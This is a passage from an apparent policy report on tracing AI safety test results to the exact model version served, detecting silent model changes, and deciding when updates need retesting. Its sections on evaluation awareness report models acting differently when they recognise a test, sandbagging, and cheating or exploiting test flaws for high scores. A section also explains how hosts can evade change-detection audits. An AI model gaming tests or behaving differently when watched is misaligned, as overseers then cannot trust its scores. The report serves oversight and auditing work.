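A developer or regulator could judge each version by the edition of the standard in force at its release, by today's edition, or by today's edition for the most serious risks only. With the invented pass marks above, GPT-4o would pass under the first rule, which keeps the old disallowed-content test, and fail under the second. Under the third, it would need up-to-date evidence on dangers such as biological weapons, but its existing results on self-harm and ordinary crime would stand.

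If each model is judged by the edition of the standard in force at its release, developers know in advance what a model has to achieve, and customers can rely on the result. A bank that has spent months checking a pinned version would not see that version's status change because the developer wrote harder questions. Nobody has to retest a model that has not changed, which keeps costs down. The rule also avoids judging an old model on a test that may have been written partly in response to that model's failures.

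Its weakness is that the result reflects past threats and testing methods. For example, people have had more than two years to find ways around GPT-4o mini's safeguards. The rule can also make a less safe model look better than a safer one. GPT-4o would keep its pass on the old set, while a new model that scored 79% in one category of the harder set would fail, even if it gave safer answers than GPT-4o to the same prompts.

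Judging every deployed version against the current edition of the safety standard lets a developer find its weakest model. The protection a developer offers depends heavily on that model, because someone looking for dangerous help can choose among all the versions in service. Using the current edition also makes sense for ordinary users, since a person harmed by a chatbot's advice is no better off because the model met the 2024 standard.

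Retesting for every new edition of a standard takes considerable work because so many versions are in service. If every new edition of Anthropic's policy had required a full retest, the company would have had to start again about once a month between February and July. It could avoid much of this work by retesting only when an edition changed a relevant threshold, test or safeguard.

Developers also have a reason not to introduce a harder test if it would immediately make dozens of products fail. OpenAI could publish Production Benchmarks partly because the low scores did not require it to withdraw anything. If a regulator attached automatic penalties to the newest edition of a test, it might end up with easier tests.

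**Today's edition for the gravest risks.** This rule focuses effort where a mistake could kill the most people. Company policies already identify such risks. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's Risk Reports come close to the rule, since they assess catastrophic risks for all public models at regular intervals, but they don't require new tests. Much of the work should be quick, because many older models are too weak to come near the thresholds.

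That last advantage is also the main problem with the rule, because developers would retest old models on the dangers they are least capable of causing and skip the subjects where their safeguards are weakest. GPT-4o's poor results on self-harm instructions would not count, although its replies could contribute to a death. The list of gravest risks also changes between editions. In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks and moved nuclear and radiological dangers to a list for further research. Even under this narrower rule, the record would have to include the source and date of the list used.

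The status in the record is best based on today's edition of the standard, because readers want to know the current risk. The objections about cost and withdrawals apply mainly to what happens after a version falls behind. On the day a new test appears, a developer can mark a version "passed only an earlier edition" without claiming that the model fails the new test or withdrawing the model. It can then retest for the most serious risks first, then for everyday harms in the most widely used versions. The row should keep the result from the version's release alongside the new one, so that readers can tell whether a lower score came from a change in the model or from a harder test.

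## Tying test results to the exact version tested

A test result can support a row in the inventory only if the model that somebody tested is the one now in service. Four links connect the two:

- The test report gives the fixed identifier of the version tested.
- Customers can still call that identifier, so other people can repeat the test.
- The weights and safeguards in service match those in the test.
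- Readers can find out which usage policy applied, because the policy determines which replies count as unsafe.

Retiring a model version makes its published test results harder to check. After Anthropic withdrew Claude Sonnet 4 from its API in mid-2026, for example, outsiders could no longer rerun an old test there to verify a published score.

The third link is the hardest to establish because the same weights can produce opposite results. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes tests of several variants of the model that shared one checkpoint (a saved state of the weights) but had different safeguards. One early variant, with OpenAI's separate biology classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every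 request. The variants with full production safeguards refused throughout.

A refusal rate labelled only "GPT-6.2 Astra" could be close to zero or close to 100%, depending on which safeguards were on. A usable report has to list those safeguards and the date the tester received the variant, since SecureBio got updated configurations eleven days after its first access.

Test results depend on the usage policy because graders judge replies against it. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI counts a reply as unsafe if it breaks the relevant company policy. If OpenAI tightened its rules on drug advice, a reply that passed last year could fail this year, even if the model and the question stayed the same.

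### What nine developers disclose

The Silent Updates Scorecard, which Abraham and Bucknall published as a preprint in August 2026, measures how much of this chain an outsider can check. It covers nine developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. Its 29 questions cover topics such as version names, changelogs, retirement and safety tests. Four more questions apply only to the seven hosts in the sample: Amazon Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate.

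| What an outsider can find | Developers |
|---|---|
| Version numbers or dates in model identifiers | 9 of 9 |
| A public changelog or release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| New safety tests with major releases | 6 of 9 |
| Safety comparisons between successive versions | 6 of 9 |
| A documented way to pin a snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| Changelog entries for changed behaviour in existing models | 3 or 4 of 9 |
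| Changelog entries that flag safety-relevant changes | 2 of 9 |
| The fixed identifier of the version tested | 1 of 9 |
| A way to verify that the served model is the one tested | 0 of 9 |
| A usage policy tied to particular versions | 0 of 9 |
| The snapshot behind the chat app | 0 of 7 |

The last row has a smaller total because two of the developers have no comparable chat app. The count for changed behaviour is uncertain because Abraham and Bucknall write "four of nine" but give the score as three.

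The zeros arise because these developers leave out the information that would link their test results to a deployed model. Most of them do publish a good deal of safety testing.

Anthropic is the only developer credited with naming the version it tested. Its card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the tests ran on the final released snapshot, and the model's identifier is fixed. Abraham and Bucknall consider the requirement only partly met because some of the card's dangerous-capability scores come from other internal snapshots. Anthropic still gets the full point because the scorecard doesn't give partial credit.

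The total scores are a poor guide to traceability because they also include points for things like long notice before a model is retired. OpenAI has the most points, 23 out of 37, and Meta has the fewest, 8. But on the seven questions about safety tests, Meta gets four points, the same as OpenAI, and Anthropic gets five. The host scores hardly differ, with six of the seven hosts getting three points out of four and Fireworks AI getting two.

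One person scored all the companies. A co-author then checked whether the more than 270 entries of evidence justified each score, but did not score the companies separately, so it is unknown how often two independent raters would have disagreed.

The zeros are the most reliable findings because Abraham and Bucknall searched documentation, archived pages and system-card appendices for counterexamples. They could still be out of date, since the study came out before the GPT-6 models. The scorecard also measures only public disclosure, so a developer that scores zero may have complete internal records linking every test to a served version.

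### Tracing a GPT-5 score

GPT-5 has detailed safety documentation, but its test results are still hard to tie to an exact version. Suppose a hospital's software uses the snapshot gpt-5-2025-08-07, and an auditor wants to know which results in OpenAI's system card apply to it. One test in the card added known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) to requests for help with non-violent crime. The card reports that the model avoided unsafe replies 99.5% of the time, but it labels that model gpt-5-thinking rather than using the snapshot name.

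1. The auditor looks for the snapshot's name in the card. Abraham and Bucknall found that the card uses labels such as gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, and does not match them to dated snapshots.
2. The auditor tries to work out the match. The card says that API customers get the thinking model, and the date in the snapshot's name is the day OpenAI published the card. The hospital's model is therefore probably gpt-5-thinking, but OpenAI could have tested an earlier checkpoint under the same label.
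3. The auditor checks the safeguards. The API reports a model name, but there is no public way to confirm that the weights, system prompt and classifiers match those in the test.
4. The auditor looks for the usage policy. OpenAI's policies cover its whole service, so nothing connects a particular edition of them to the version tested or to the one the hospital uses.

The 99.5% result is useful evidence about GPT-5, but the auditor cannot show that it applies to the hospital's model. OpenAI could establish the first link, between label and snapshot, by adding one sentence to the card that identifies which snapshot each label refers to.

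Matching a score to the wrong version could make a large difference. On the same test, gpt-5-main scored 93.4%, which means it gave unsafe replies about 13 times as often as gpt-5-thinking. ChatGPT users could get either one, chosen by a router that OpenAI kept training on signals such as users switching models. After users reached a usage limit, smaller "mini" versions answered instead, so no single score in the card covers everything a ChatGPT user got from "GPT-5".

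OpenAI also offered gpt-5-thinking-pro, which is gpt-5-thinking with extra computation for each answer. OpenAI did not rerun the safety tests in that setting because it considered the gpt-5-thinking results strong proxies. That is reasonable for many of the tests, since the underlying model is the same, but the record should state that the results came from gpt-5-thinking.

The problem also affects older models in the card. GPT-4o's 93.7% on the jailbreak test, like the card's other comparison scores, comes from the latest version of the model, so a customer who had pinned an earlier GPT-4o snapshot could not assume the score applied to it.

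### A moving alias and a content hash

DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat has been available since May 2024 and went through ten releases in nineteen months. At one point DeepSeek upgraded both deepseek-chat and another name, deepseek-coder, to its V2.5 model, keeping both names so that customers' software would continue to work. Reusing a name is convenient for customers who always want the newest model, but a customer who repeats an old test of deepseek-chat may be testing a different model.

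Replicate, which hosts AI models, identifies each deployed version by a hash of its contents and lets customers call older versions by their hashes. A tester can record the hash with the result and request exactly the same version months later. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent at any other company in their sample.

A hash is much better for the tester than an alias, but a customer who never receives the files must still trust Replicate to run the version that the hash identifies. A hash of a model also doesn't cover a filter that a product builder adds later. Developers of closed models could publish one hash for the weights and another for the safeguard settings, and return both with every reply. An inspector with access to the company's servers could then check that the hashes were correct.

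### Contract terms that restrict outside testing

When a developer does not link its test results to the exact version tested, outsiders can run their own tests on the served model. They can also compare its replies over time for statistical signs of a change. Both require permission, and Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers had terms that could restrict such use.

Cohere's terms explicitly prohibit using its service for benchmarking, or measuring a model's performance on a set of tests. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against using their services to compete with them. Abraham and Bucknall count these clauses as restrictions because a company could apply them to benchmarking. This is debatable, since an academic who measures refusal rates is not obviously building a competing product.

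The concern has some basis in practice. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its API under a competing-product clause, and press reports listed benchmarking among the reasons. But OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a university.

Independent tests of closed models are still published. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* describes results from Gray Swan, a start-up that says it pays for its public assessments and controls the conclusions. Gray Swan measured how often models exploited flaws in a test to get a high score without doing the task. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Developers' terms evidently have not stopped all critical testing, but they may mainly affect smaller groups that cannot risk a legal dispute or the loss of access.

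Abraham and Bucknall propose triggers for retesting, along with legal protection for good-faith, non-commercial testing by researchers and auditors. Without that protection, a developer can publish extensive safety results and still decide who may check them.

### Why developers disclose so little

Security is one possible reason, since publishing a system prompt or the rules of a classifier could help people get round them. But a developer can publish a snapshot's name or a hash of its weights without revealing the weights. It could also number each configuration of its safeguards and publish the number and date without the contents. Attackers might infer from a new number that the developer had just repaired something, but they could also learn that by retrying a jailbreak that used to work.

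Developers can show outside assessors more sensitive details in confidence. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that on 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, giving them access to material such as model checkpoints, source code and monitoring systems. Apollo can publish its conclusions, though OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information. These first assessments focus on training and internal use, so they will not establish which version customers receive. An assessor could check that with similar access to the systems that serve customers.

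Another possible reason for leaving a repair out of the record is speed. A developer that discovers its model is giving out instructions for a weapon should not have to finish a long report before fixing the fault. This justifies some delay in publishing a record of the repair, but not omitting it, because the developer can add a dated entry to a changelog afterwards. OpenAI did something similar with the image fault in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It also published a separate safety card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), for a further update to those models on 7 October.

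Chat apps present a more serious problem because there may be no single snapshot to disclose. A developer may be running several experiments at once, with a router that sends similar questions to different models. The developer could still list every snapshot the app might use, or let users see the identifier of the snapshot that produced each reply, without explaining how the router works.

Commercial interests probably also discourage disclosure. Abraham and Bucknall expect developers to resist stricter disclosure rules because they would raise costs, expose companies to more audits and limit their freedom to change models. A host that runs a model at lower precision to save money may also prefer that customers not know. These reasons are understandable, but the missing information is still just as important for safety. Together AI already publishes the precision of its models, so disclosing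 at least that much is practical.

### Models that recognise tests

Even if the tested and served versions match exactly, the model may behave differently in testing than in deployment. It may recognise that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. If it changes its behaviour as a result, the test score will not accurately predict how it behaves for users.

Models already showed some ability to recognize tests in 2025. That year, Needham and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 transcripts and asked them which came from tests, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. On a scale from 0.5 (random guesses) to 1 (no mistakes), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on tasks where a model worked with tools. The models also guessed "test" too often. In June 2026, Constantin reported in *Chinese AI models are learning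 to detect safety tests* that the research group Neo Research had found the same ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

In early December 2026, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledged that evaluation awareness can make a developer overestimate or underestimate how often a model will misbehave in use. More capable models are better at noticing clues that they are being tested, such as inconsistent tool responses or obstacles that look planted. If a developer keeps a test unchanged to compare versions, the test may therefore seem less realistic to newer models.

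The statement drew on *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study of six models by two OpenAI researchers. It compared how often the models respected warnings during a safety test and in similar real work. The real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six models respected warnings less often in the test, although models might be expected to behave better when they know they are being tested. The gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

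The models' written reasoning suggests an explanation. They mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. Their beliefs about what the test was measuring seem to have mattered more than whether they noticed it. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads), it had a reason to ignore a genuine warning as a planted attack, and it succeeded only 22.8% of the time.

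Hsu and Arnesen also tested this explanation. Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference. Their scores rose substantially when they were told the correct objective and fell when they were told the wrong one. This experiment is stronger evidence than the correlation alone because the researchers changed only the description of the test.

The size of the gap is less certain because the test cases and real cases were only roughly comparable, as Infobae notes, and six models are a small sample. OpenAI adds that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use. The test may therefore be more useful for ranking versions than for deciding whether one meets a pass mark. With a gap of 10 to 37 points, a model that scored 50% in the test might respect warnings 60% to 87% of the time in similar real work.

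Evaluation awareness can also make a model look safer than it is. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task with a tempting way to cheat, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. These figures come from a few days' work on one deliberately obvious task, so they do not show how often Fable 5.2 cheats for customers.

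The effect can go in either direction, so a developer cannot correct for it by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points. The difference between Fable 5.1 and 5.2 also suggests that a check on one version may not apply to the next. The record for each version should therefore include how often the model appeared to recognise the test and how its test results compared with its behaviour in real use.

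Counts of how often a model recognises a test may be too low if they rely on its written reasoning, because the model can recognise a test without mentioning it. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 risk report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. The report also warns of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities. A low score could then lead a developer to apply weaker safeguards than the model needs. The problem may be growing at OpenAI too. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2, which reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

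OpenAI tries to make tests more realistic by taking real conversations, removing identifying details and having different models continue them. For tasks that involve tools, another AI model simulates the tools' responses, but mistakes in the simulation can still reveal that the setting is artificial. OpenAI also monitors models during real work, which avoids staging a test. But users and tasks change, which makes versions hard to compare this way. Rare failures may also take a long time to appear, and there will be little evidence of this kind for a newly released version.

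## Checking from outside whether the served model has changed

None of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall studied lets outsiders confirm which model it is serving, so an outsider has to work from the model's replies. The usual method is to collect replies from a reference and from the service, then test whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain.

An unchanged model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Services usually pick each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, and a setting called "temperature" controls how random the choice is. Even at temperature zero, small differences in hardware and software can change the result. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 questions to various services at temperature zero and never got outputs that exactly matched those from their own copies of the models.

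What a test can show depends on what the auditor compares the served model with. If the model is open, the auditor can run the published weights. For a closed model, the auditor usually has only earlier replies from the same service, which can reveal a later change but not whether the service was running the evaluated version at the start. An evaluator such as METR or SecureBio could save the model's replies to some private prompts during its safety tests, then send the same prompts to the released model and compare the replies.

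### Comparing samples of output

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use only the text of the replies. Their auditor picks about 25 prompts and collects an average of ten replies to each from both the reference and the service. The auditor then compares pairs of replies to the same prompt, counting the positions at which their tokens match. The statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is:

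average matches within the reference + average matches within the service − 2 × average matches between the two

Suppose two reference replies match at 20 of 50 positions on average, and so do two replies from the service. If a reference reply and a service reply also match at 20, the statistic is zero. If they match at only 14, the statistic is 20 + 20 − (2 × 14) = 12. To judge whether 12 is large, the auditor can shuffle all the replies into two random groups, recalculate the statistic, and repeat this 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value of 12 or more, the auditor concludes that the service differs from the reference.

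In simulations, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real change) of 77.4% against changes such as quantization and watermarking. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit precision. The test caught every swap between unrelated models, but only about three-quarters of swaps between some closely related Llama models.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints (each a particular model on a particular host) serving four of Meta's Llama models, at under $1 per audit. Eleven failed, meaning they differed from Meta's weights at both 16-bit and 32-bit precision. Every Perplexity endpoint failed, and Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. Every Together AI endpoint passed. The paper discloses that Liang, a coauthor, co-founded Together AI, and states that the company did not see the results before publication.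 The test doesn't show why an endpoint differs, so the 11 failures could come from quantization, watermarking or faulty settings.

### Tracking the probabilities of the next word

Before producing each token, a model calculates a probability for every token it could use. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, known as log probabilities. These can reveal small shifts in a model long before its wording changes.

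Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. Fine-tuning and quantization usually alter weights throughout a model, so they affect its answer even to a meaningless prompt. The test has four steps:

1. Send "x" repeatedly and record the log probabilities of the likeliest first tokens.
2. Average each token's value over the earlier requests, and again over the later ones.
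3. Find the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, then average those differences to get the statistic.
4. Shuffle the requests between the two groups to see how often chance alone gives a statistic that large.

The researchers tried this on 290 altered versions of five small open models, sending ten requests before and ten after each change. They measured accuracy by AUC, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation of changed from unchanged models. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915, compared with 0.670 for Model Equality Testing, and it could detect a single step of fine-tuning. It was worse at detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less.

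The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed any of them. Chauvin and colleagues contacted four of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details. The 37 changes could include new hardware or server software as well as new weights, because the method cannot distinguish between these causes.

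The test's main weakness is that it needs log probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned. Anthropic's API did not offer them in March 2025, according to Cai and colleagues. Providers can also make the test more expensive by setting a minimum output length. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

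### Cheap repeated probes

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, get similar accuracy from text alone. They look for prompts, which they call border inputs, where two tokens are almost tied as the most likely first token. At temperature zero, a model gives the same first token every time if that token is clearly the most likely, and a slight change in the model's weights will rarely alter that. But when two tokens are nearly tied, the same change can put one of them clearly ahead.

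Their analysis expresses this as a signal-to-noise ratio, where the signal is the effect of the change and the noise is random variation in the replies. As the temperature approaches zero, the ratio falls to zero if a single token is most likely, but if two or more tie for most likely, it grows without limit for almost any change in the weights.

To find border inputs, the auditor sends random one-token prompts three times each and keeps those that don't get the same answer every time. At most of the services studied, finding one took fewer than 1,500 requests. The auditor then sends five border inputs 50 times each to build a reference. For each later check, the auditor sends the same five inputs three times each, or 15 requests in all.

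The statistic is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each token's share of the replies in the two samples. Suppose the reference for one prompt is 50% "Yes" and 50% "No". Three new replies of "Yes" give a distance of 0.5, while two of "Yes" and one of "No" give 0.17. An unchanged model would give three identical replies a quarter of the time, so relying on a single prompt would cause frequent false alarms. All five prompts would do this by chance only about once in 1,000 checks, so the auditor averages the distance over them.

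In a live trial, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's changelog confirms one of them, which occurred on 29 January 2026 when the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a model twice the size.

The method does not work on every endpoint. In a larger search, the researchers found border inputs at 73% to 78% of 131 endpoints. They could not test OpenAI's gpt-oss models on Amazon Bedrock because the service hides the reasoning that comes before the answer. They also left out expensive endpoints, so the success rate may differ for the most advanced models.

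| Method | Access needed | Size of one check | Accuracy in controlled tests (AUC) | Yearly cost of hourly sampling | Found on live services |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text | About 250 replies of up to 50 tokens | 0.67 | $146 | 11 of 31 endpoints differed from the reference |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | 10 one-token replies | 0.915 | $0.14 | 37 suspected changes at 189 endpoints |
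| Border inputs | Text, at temperature zero | 15 one-token replies | 0.9 | $2.20 | 8 lasting changes at 53 endpoints |

The costs use GPT-4.1 prices. The first two are for spreading the requests for one check over several hours, while the third is for sending all 15 every hour. The border-input score comes from a slightly different set of altered models, so the gap between 0.9 and 0.915 means little.

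### How a substituted model can escape detection

The tests above assume that nobody is trying to defeat them. Cai and colleagues studied the case where a host charges for one model and secretly serves a cheaper one. The substitute may never have had the safety tests the customer is relying on.

Simple checks worked poorly. Programs trained to recognise a model's writing style did no better than guessing at telling a model from its quantized version. Asking the model to identify itself produced at best a family name, and a system prompt could often make it give a false answer. Quantization also barely changed scores on ordinary benchmarks. Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, before quantization and 77.84% after.

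When a host sent 20% of requests to a quantized version and the rest to the genuine model, Model Equality Testing raised an alarm no more often than it would by chance. For smaller models, it detected the quantized version less than 20% of the time even when every reply came from that version. An auditor therefore can't count on the original study's median detection rate of 77.4% for any given model.

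Mixed service also happens by accident. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites Anthropic's account of bugs in 2025 that went unnoticed for weeks, including routing errors that affected up to 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests. An outside test that cannot detect a 20% mixture might well have missed these errors too, although a badly configured server may be easier to detect than a quantized model.

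A dishonest host can also recognise the auditor's prompts and send only those to the genuine model. Repeated requests consisting of the letter "x" are easy to spot. The auditor can make the prompts harder to spot by changing them often and making them resemble ordinary use, but this loses much of the saving. Cai and colleagues consider log probabilities the strongest evidence available from software alone, but a host can stop providing them.

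The risk is probably highest with unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs" that claim to provide well-known models, and found that one reseller's GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini gave statistically different answers from the official versions on maths and science questions. It warns that passing such a test does not certify a service, because the test covers only the sampled prompts. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) estimates what share of requests a reseller sends to another model, rather than giving only a yes-or-no result.

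### A changed model is not always less safe

All three methods respond to any difference in the output, including one that makes the model safer. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared OpenAI's March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and many people misread the study as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

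The June version did better on safety. It directly answered 5% of 100 sensitive questions, down from 21%. With a popular jailbreak added, it answered 31%, down from 78%.

The fall in the maths score was also not clear evidence of lost ability. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* pointed out that the study's first edition had tested only prime numbers. The March model nearly always guessed "prime" and the June model "composite". Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers and still found a large drop. Their critics had used harder composites, with no factors below 30, and found both versions about equally poor. The two results are consistent if the March model could identify easy composites, such as even numbers, but not hard ones.

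The code results had a similar problem. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. Without the marks, 70% passed. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were improving or declining. Chishti and colleagues say the drop to 10% happened "without any version change", but the study compared two named snapshots, so the drop is not evidence of a silent update.

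A model can become less safe without the probes detecting a change. For example, if a developer switched off a classifier that blocks requests about weapons, the model's answer to "x" would stay the same. To find out whether a service has become less safe, an auditor has to send it dangerous requests, where the terms of service allow this, and count the refusals.

### How many prompts a safety check needs

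Suppose a model refused 98% of dangerous requests in its original evaluation, and an auditor wants to know if the rate falls to 95%. That sounds like a small drop, but the model would be giving harmful replies two and a half times as often. The auditor accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall (the power). The number of prompts needed for each version is roughly:

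(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.98 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.05) ÷ (0.98 − 0.95)² ≈ 585

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The second bracket reflects how much the two refusal rates vary by chance. A slightly more exact formula gives 588, so the auditor needs about 590 prompts each for the original version and the one now in service. Detecting a fall from 98% to 97% would take about 3,800 prompts for each version.

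An overall refusal rate can also hide a serious fall in one area. Chishti and colleagues recommend scoring each type of risk separately. With 16 policy areas, as in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, detecting the same three-point fall in any one area would take about 9,400 prompts per version.

Running the check every day at a 5% significance level would produce about 18 false alarms a year for an unchanged model (365 × 0.05), around half of which would suggest that it had become safer. Across the 50 or so text models that OpenAI and Anthropic had in service in November 2026, that would be roughly 900 a year. Staff would probably start ignoring the alarms, including the real ones.

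### Reducing false alarms

One remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by 365, which is called the Bonferroni correction. This keeps the chance of any false alarm during the year to 5% or less, but the auditor would then need about 1,600 prompts per version to keep the same power.

A cheaper option is to repeat the test with new prompts after each alarm and act only if the second test agrees. Two false alarms in a row would occur about once a year if the tests were independent. But the chance of detecting a real fall from 98% to 95% on a given day drops from 80% to 64%.

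Both calculations can go wrong if every check uses the same reference sample. If the model happened to refuse unusually often in that sample, every later day would look worse. The auditor can't collect more reference replies once the model may have changed, so the original sample should be much larger than the daily ones.

The monitoring studies used stricter rules. Researchers tracking log probabilities reported a change only when the statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and passed a fixed minimum. Those using border inputs required the average distance to stay below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for just as long. Such rules filter out brief disturbances, but they can miss a fault that lasts only a day or two.

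An auditor can also add up evidence from one day to the next. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this approach, which raises an alarm when a running statistic passes a set threshold. In a classic version called CUSUM, an auditor who sends 100 dangerous requests a day would add 0.92 points for each harmful reply and subtract 0.03 for each refusal. These values come from the natural logarithms of 5% ÷ 2% and 95% ÷ 98%. If the total is below zero at the end of the day, the auditor resets it to zero.

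While the model refuses 98% of requests, the daily score averages −1.2, so the total keeps returning to zero. If refusals fall to 95%, the total rises by about 1.6 a day. An alarm threshold of 8.2 would produce at most one false alarm every ten years on average and would detect the drop in about five days, or 500 prompts. This assumes the auditor knows the original 98% rate accurately and each day's results are independent.

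An auditor could sensibly combine hourly probes with a smaller number of safety tests. The auditor would run a safety test whenever the probes raised an alarm, and also on a regular schedule to catch changes in classifiers that the probes can't detect.

### Proof from the server

A developer or host that cooperates can provide stronger evidence than an outsider can get from the model's replies. For example, it can run the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the server's operator cannot secretly alter. The hardware computes a hash of the software and weights loaded there and signs it with a key from the chip's manufacturer. A customer can check the signature and compare the hash with one in a published safety report.

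This shows that the approved files are running, provided the customer trusts the manufacturer. Someone also has to inspect the hashed software. Otherwise, a match proves only that the same unknown program is running.

The protection appears to slow the model modestly. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia H100 chip with and without it. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protection reduced output by about 3%, from 971 to 943 tokens a second. With a single request, it reduced output by about 15%. They did not test a large model spread over many chips, which the protection could slow more.

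Another option is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a customer check mathematically that a reply came from running particular weights on a particular prompt, without seeing the weights. The customer doesn't have to trust the chip, but the calculations are very slow. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model. According to Chauvin and colleagues, a 2024 system called zkLLM needed several minutes for a language model with 13 billion parameters, and each proof was about 200 kilobytes.

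Producing a full proof for every chatbot reply is too slow, but a developer could do so for a small random sample, chosen after it had sent the replies. TOPLOC, a method from 2025, takes much less computation because it uses compact fingerprints instead of full proofs, but it still requires the provider's cooperation.

Trusted hardware and cryptographic proofs establish which files produced a reply, but they don't show that the model is safe. Somebody still has to connect those files to a test that meets the current standard. Proof about the weights also leaves out the system prompt, classifiers and router unless the developer includes them. If it includes the classifiers, every small update to one will change the hash, and the developer will have to decide whether the old test results still apply.

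## Deciding when an update needs new safety tests

A developer that changes a deployed system can rely on the existing safety results, run a short regression test, or repeat the full evaluation. A regression test runs a set of prompts on the new version to check that it still handles them properly. A program can grade most of the replies, so the test is quick. A full evaluation can take weeks. It also includes tests of dangerous abilities and attempts by experts to get round the safeguards, and sometimes involves outside testers.

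An update that changes a model's weights clearly needs a new safety test, and one that only corrects a price on a website does not. Harder cases include a reworded system prompt, a faster way of running the same weights, or a classifier that blocks slightly fewer requests. Developers need rules, known as triggers, to decide which test each kind of change requires. They should write these rules before making the change, because a team with a finished update and a launch date has a reason to call the change minor.

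### Triggers in law and in the EU's code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has a detailed set of triggers. Developers sign it voluntarily, and following it helps them show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models. For each one, the developer sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report, which explains why the risks are acceptable. The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" this explanation. The Code's examples include:

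- The model's abilities, tendencies or access to tools change materially, for instance through further training or more computing power per answer.
- People use the model, or build it into products, in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or near miss occurs with this model or a similar one.
- Much better test methods appear, or other developments suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate.

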